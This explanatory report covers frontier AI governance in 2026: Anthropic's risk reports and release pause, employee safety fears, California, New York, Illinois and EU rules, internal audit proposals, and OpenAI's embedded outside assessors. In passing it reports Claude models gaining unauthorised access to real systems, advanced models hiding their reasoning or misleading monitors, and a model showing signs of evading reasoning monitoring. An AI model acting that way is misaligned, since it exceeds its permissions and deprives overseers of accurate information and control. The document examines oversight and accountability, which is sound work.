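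*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction. Anthropic's models had become so good at the best tests that the results no longer showed much about their limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

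The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that these reports would be useful, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he admitted he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The old policy required summaries for each new model and might never have produced such a broad account of the company's mistakes, so the 2026 policy is stronger in this respect.

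The disclosure did not lead Anthropic to pause. Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The article contrasted this with OpenAI's decision days later to pause some of its work. Anthropic's position depends on it following those safeguards, and the gap in the bioweapons filters had shown that it might not. In July, Anthropic had also reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Axios reported that the models had accidentally been given internet access during testing.

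### A resignation and a crossed threshold

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

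Those two judgements are compatible because a Risk Report mostly covers existing models, while much of the fear is about their successors. Anthropic's reporting channel is also of limited use for a complaint like Coxon's. It suits an employee who thinks the company has broken its policy, but Anthropic could follow the policy fully and still be moving too fast.

Amodei (2026) made a similar point about speed that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The essay also proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has since begun working with some.

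On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, and announcing the finding before a particular model made it unavoidable was the cautious choice.

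The finding makes it clearer what was lost in the February revision. Under the 2025 text, a model that crossed the closest equivalent threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which is designed to stop thieves working for a state. Anthropic now has plans for better security and monitoring, and the 2026 text requires it to delay only if its competitors are far behind or similarly careful.

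Even without such a rule, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company disclosed this in its share prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal liability, so the claim deserves more weight than one in a press release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target. A single delay before the company went public is not enough evidence to tell.

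### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some feared executives would put profit first.

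OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

The sources were anonymous, and the article does not show how many colleagues agreed with them, but two dozen people are hard to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees. Their account also suggests that detection was working, since staff had found the problems before release. It remained uncertain whether executives would act, and Anthropic's policy no longer settled that in advance.

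Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), which cited a new essay by Amodei. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic held back release before adopting a rule that required it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped to formalise over time.

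Amodei still thought stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The pause in general release also left the company free to train more capable models and use them itself.

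## State and EU laws, internal audit and outside assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily and could loosen them at any time. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. All four regimes let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain, so the effect of these laws depends largely on who reviews the frameworks and checks that companies follow them.

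### What the four regimes require

| Regime | Internal structure | Own framework and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company's choice | Must publish and follow a framework, and report on new models and serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company's choice | Closely modelled on California's, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Similar to California's |
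| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Four kinds of responsibility for risk, each assigned to someone | Signatories must follow a framework and report to the regulator |

SB 53 applies in full to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively itself. It must also describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law doesn't specify what these should be. A company could apparently give a safety committee a veto or let the chief executive decide alone, as long as it described and followed the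 arrangement. The FTC's order against Meta was more prescriptive, since it required a privacy review before every launch.

Under SB 53, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the law had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to explain why it narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, but it could still have made the change.

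The law covers internal deployment, which many launch reviews miss. Companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. According to a California State Assembly summary of the bill, late amendments made these risk summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

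Under California law, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of such incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face probably did not qualify on that ground. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

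New York's RAISE Act originally required companies to designate senior compliance staff, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced most of it with rules like California's. The final act also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, though companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours. The text published by the New York State Senate includes a section on rulemaking authority, which may let the state add detail later.

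Illinois requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, an outside check that New York dropped. Its law is the first in any state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could get a clean report. Facebook's privacy programme also passed an outside assessment before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

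The EU comes closest to prescribing an internal structure. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under the code's eighth commitment, on who is responsible for risk, signatories must assign and document responsibility for checking their risk management, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*).

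The code distinguishes overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the process works. A company can meet the commitment by giving oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executives who run research and products, monitoring to an executive who does not run them, and assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit. The rule on monitoring addresses a conflict of interest that has appeared at several companies. At OpenAI, for example, the head of safety reports to an executive who also oversees research, although OpenAI may satisfy the code by assigning the monitoring to someone else.

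### Penalties and enforcement

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million.

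A $1 million fine under SB 53 would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest company the law fully covers. Some Spanish privacy officers said large companies budgeted for fines as if they were a tax, and AI companies could afford to do the same with California's. However, a company that repeatedly broke its framework might face several fines, and a public lawsuit over catastrophic risk could drive away customers and investors worth more to it than the penalties.

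No fine under any of the four regimes appears to have become public by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. The laws' effect so far is therefore easiest to see in the documents companies have written to comply with them.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its duties under California's law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

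OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns the legal department to oversee updates to the framework and determine which are required. The Safety Advisory Group, executives and several senior officers may propose updates. One of the officers named is the Head of Preparedness, whose team OpenAI disbanded two months later, according to the Financial Times. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

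Before deploying a model, OpenAI must document why the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework describes this justification as "informed by recommendations" from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate", so the group is still advisory. The framework rules out deployment if the risk is unacceptable, but doesn't specify who makes that judgement. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

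There is a good argument for having two documents. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. If OpenAI had only one document, its lawyers might remove any ambitious commitment that researchers could later fail to meet. A separate Preparedness Framework lets experts set demanding goals and revise them as they learn more.

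However, this makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce. OpenAI could meet the legal minimum while weakening its other promises, and a compliant document might reassure regulators who never look at the other one. This would be symbolic compliance, and vague wording makes it easier. In the section on outside experts, for instance, OpenAI writes only that it "may" ask for their input.

The Preparedness Framework still has some indirect legal force because SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, California might have grounds to sue.

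In some ways the legal document also covers more than the voluntary one. It covers harm starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the scale in the Preparedness Framework. It also has a category for loss of control, whose second tier includes a model that can reliably evade monitoring of its reasoning. The Preparedness Framework had no threshold for this danger, although GPT-6 Astra showed signs of it in tests. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", so it is unclear how much they would restrict a launch.

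The category for harmful manipulation is weaker still. It has no tiers, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may deal with this risk better than testing models beforehand. That may be right for an organised influence campaign, which develops over time, but it leaves reviewers with nothing to measure in this category before a launch, even though the document lists manipulation as a risk that OpenAI manages.

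The split would be safer if OpenAI kept thresholds and tests in a document its experts can change easily, and put in the legal framework the rules on who approves a launch, who can object and what record OpenAI keeps. Experts often need to revise thresholds and tests, but these rules depend much less on new research, so including them in the framework would not restrict the experts. Breaking them would then clearly fall under SB 53.

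### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large organisations divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first consists of the teams whose work creates the risk, such as AI developers, who are expected to control it day to day. The second consists of safety reviewers, compliance officers and others who set rules for those teams and check their work. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two work as intended and reports to the board.

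An internal auditor would not normally decide whether a model is safe. At Google, an auditor could have compared the reviewers' original evaluation of Bard with the one senior leaders received, and told the board if someone had removed a recommendation to stop. At OpenAI, an auditor might have told directors about the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India.

AI companies have published little about this kind of check. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing assurance covered a company's governance as a whole. Outside testers mostly examined particular abilities and safeguards.

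### How internal audit could work

Gomez and colleagues propose three levels of audit, which differ in how long their findings stay useful and how much they disrupt the company.

| Level | What auditors would ask | Findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do tests reveal the model's dangerous abilities, and do its safeguards hold? | Quickly | High |
| System | Do access controls, monitoring and emergency procedures work in practice? | More slowly | Medium |
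| Governance | Did the right people make the decision with the right information? | Slowly | Low |

Anthropic's failure to run its bioweapons filters on contractors' conversations shows why a company might need more than one level of audit. Testing the filters would not have revealed the gap, because they may have worked perfectly wherever Anthropic used them. A system audit that compared a list of everyone using the models with the filters' records could have found it. A governance audit might have missed it, since the written policy looked sound. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and procedures but had not patched known software flaws that hackers exploited in 2017.

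The proposal favours a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees know the company's systems and can handle its secrets more safely, while outsiders add skills and credibility. Employees who recently helped design a safeguard should wait before auditing it. The company can restrict its most sensitive material to the internal auditors, but outside specialists then have to rely partly on what those auditors tell them.

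Timing is harder, because companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas only once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could be released between audits. The proposal includes more frequent audits after serious incidents, continuous automated checks, and rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. These audits can improve later reviews, but they can't replace a review before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical, so even a rapid review would have finished too late to inform the launch.

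The proposal draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues did not test it at an AI company. Its most obvious weakness is that audits may add more paperwork. Auditors request documents, interview staff and track whether teams have made promised changes, all of which takes time from safety staff who may already be overloaded. Auditors also tend to examine a company's controls instead of the work itself, as Michael Power has argued. Governance audits, which rely mainly on interviews and documents, are the cheapest kind, so a company that mainly wanted a favourable certificate would have good reason to choose them.

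Auditors can avoid part of this problem by repeating some of the reviews. Suppose 10% of a company's reviews missed a serious fault that a careful second reviewer would find. An auditor who repeated 20 randomly chosen reviews would have an 88% chance of finding at least one such fault (1 − 0.9^20). If only 2% of the reviews had missed one, the chance would fall to 33%. A modest sample can therefore expose widespread box-checking but will often miss a rare failure, and for AI the rare failures may be the worst. The company would still need to examine its riskiest launches individually.

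### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Some of the terms differ between assessors.

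| Subject | Internal audit, as proposed by Gomez and colleagues | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unrestricted in principle, with limits on who sees the most sensitive material | Selected models, data and staff |
| Disputes | Auditors report directly to the board | Transluce can appeal to executives and the board's safety committee |
| Publication | Findings go to the board | Public reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
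| Power to stop a release | The board decides what to do | None among the terms Transluce lists |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms on which an outside assessor gets access to an AI company. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can see models' unedited reasoning, records of earlier tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

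The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. This partly makes up for a change in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group's cases no longer go to the board automatically. Directors will have one source of information that does not depend on Altman or his staff, though only about the subjects in Transluce's assignment.

The public will learn less, because Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Axios, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were most worried about such models in November. Axon's ethics board had a similar restriction on unannounced products.

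OpenAI has loosened its control over what assessors publish. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's new agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI's redactions affect the conclusions, Apollo can explain how. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it could delay a warning about a model already in use.

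Apollo's agreement is more restrictive about conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It also has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

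The restrictions on employee contact probably do more harm than those on publication. Assessors can tell readers what OpenAI removed from a report, but they can't describe a problem they never heard about. Embedding assessors was supposed to make it easier for employees to talk to them, but a worried engineer may not speak frankly if the company has to know about the conversation. OpenAI could let employees speak privately to assessors and still protect its legitimate secrets by checking the report before publication.

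Independence also varies. METR can set its own priorities within its assignment, which covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire may be very useful to OpenAI, but this arrangement makes it less like an auditor. Mowshowitz was still glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let credible outsiders in.

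The assessors have no veto, so they must rely on executives, directors or the public to act on their findings. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warned that such work "may not amount to much" if it had little influence on development decisions. OpenAI could increase that influence without giving outsiders a veto, for example by requiring leadership to respond to each serious finding in writing before the next major release and send the response to the board's committee.

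The limits on access soon caused a dispute. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. The article said Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against their users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Apollo had insisted on the right to describe such limits publicly, so readers at least know not to treat an inconclusive report as favourable.
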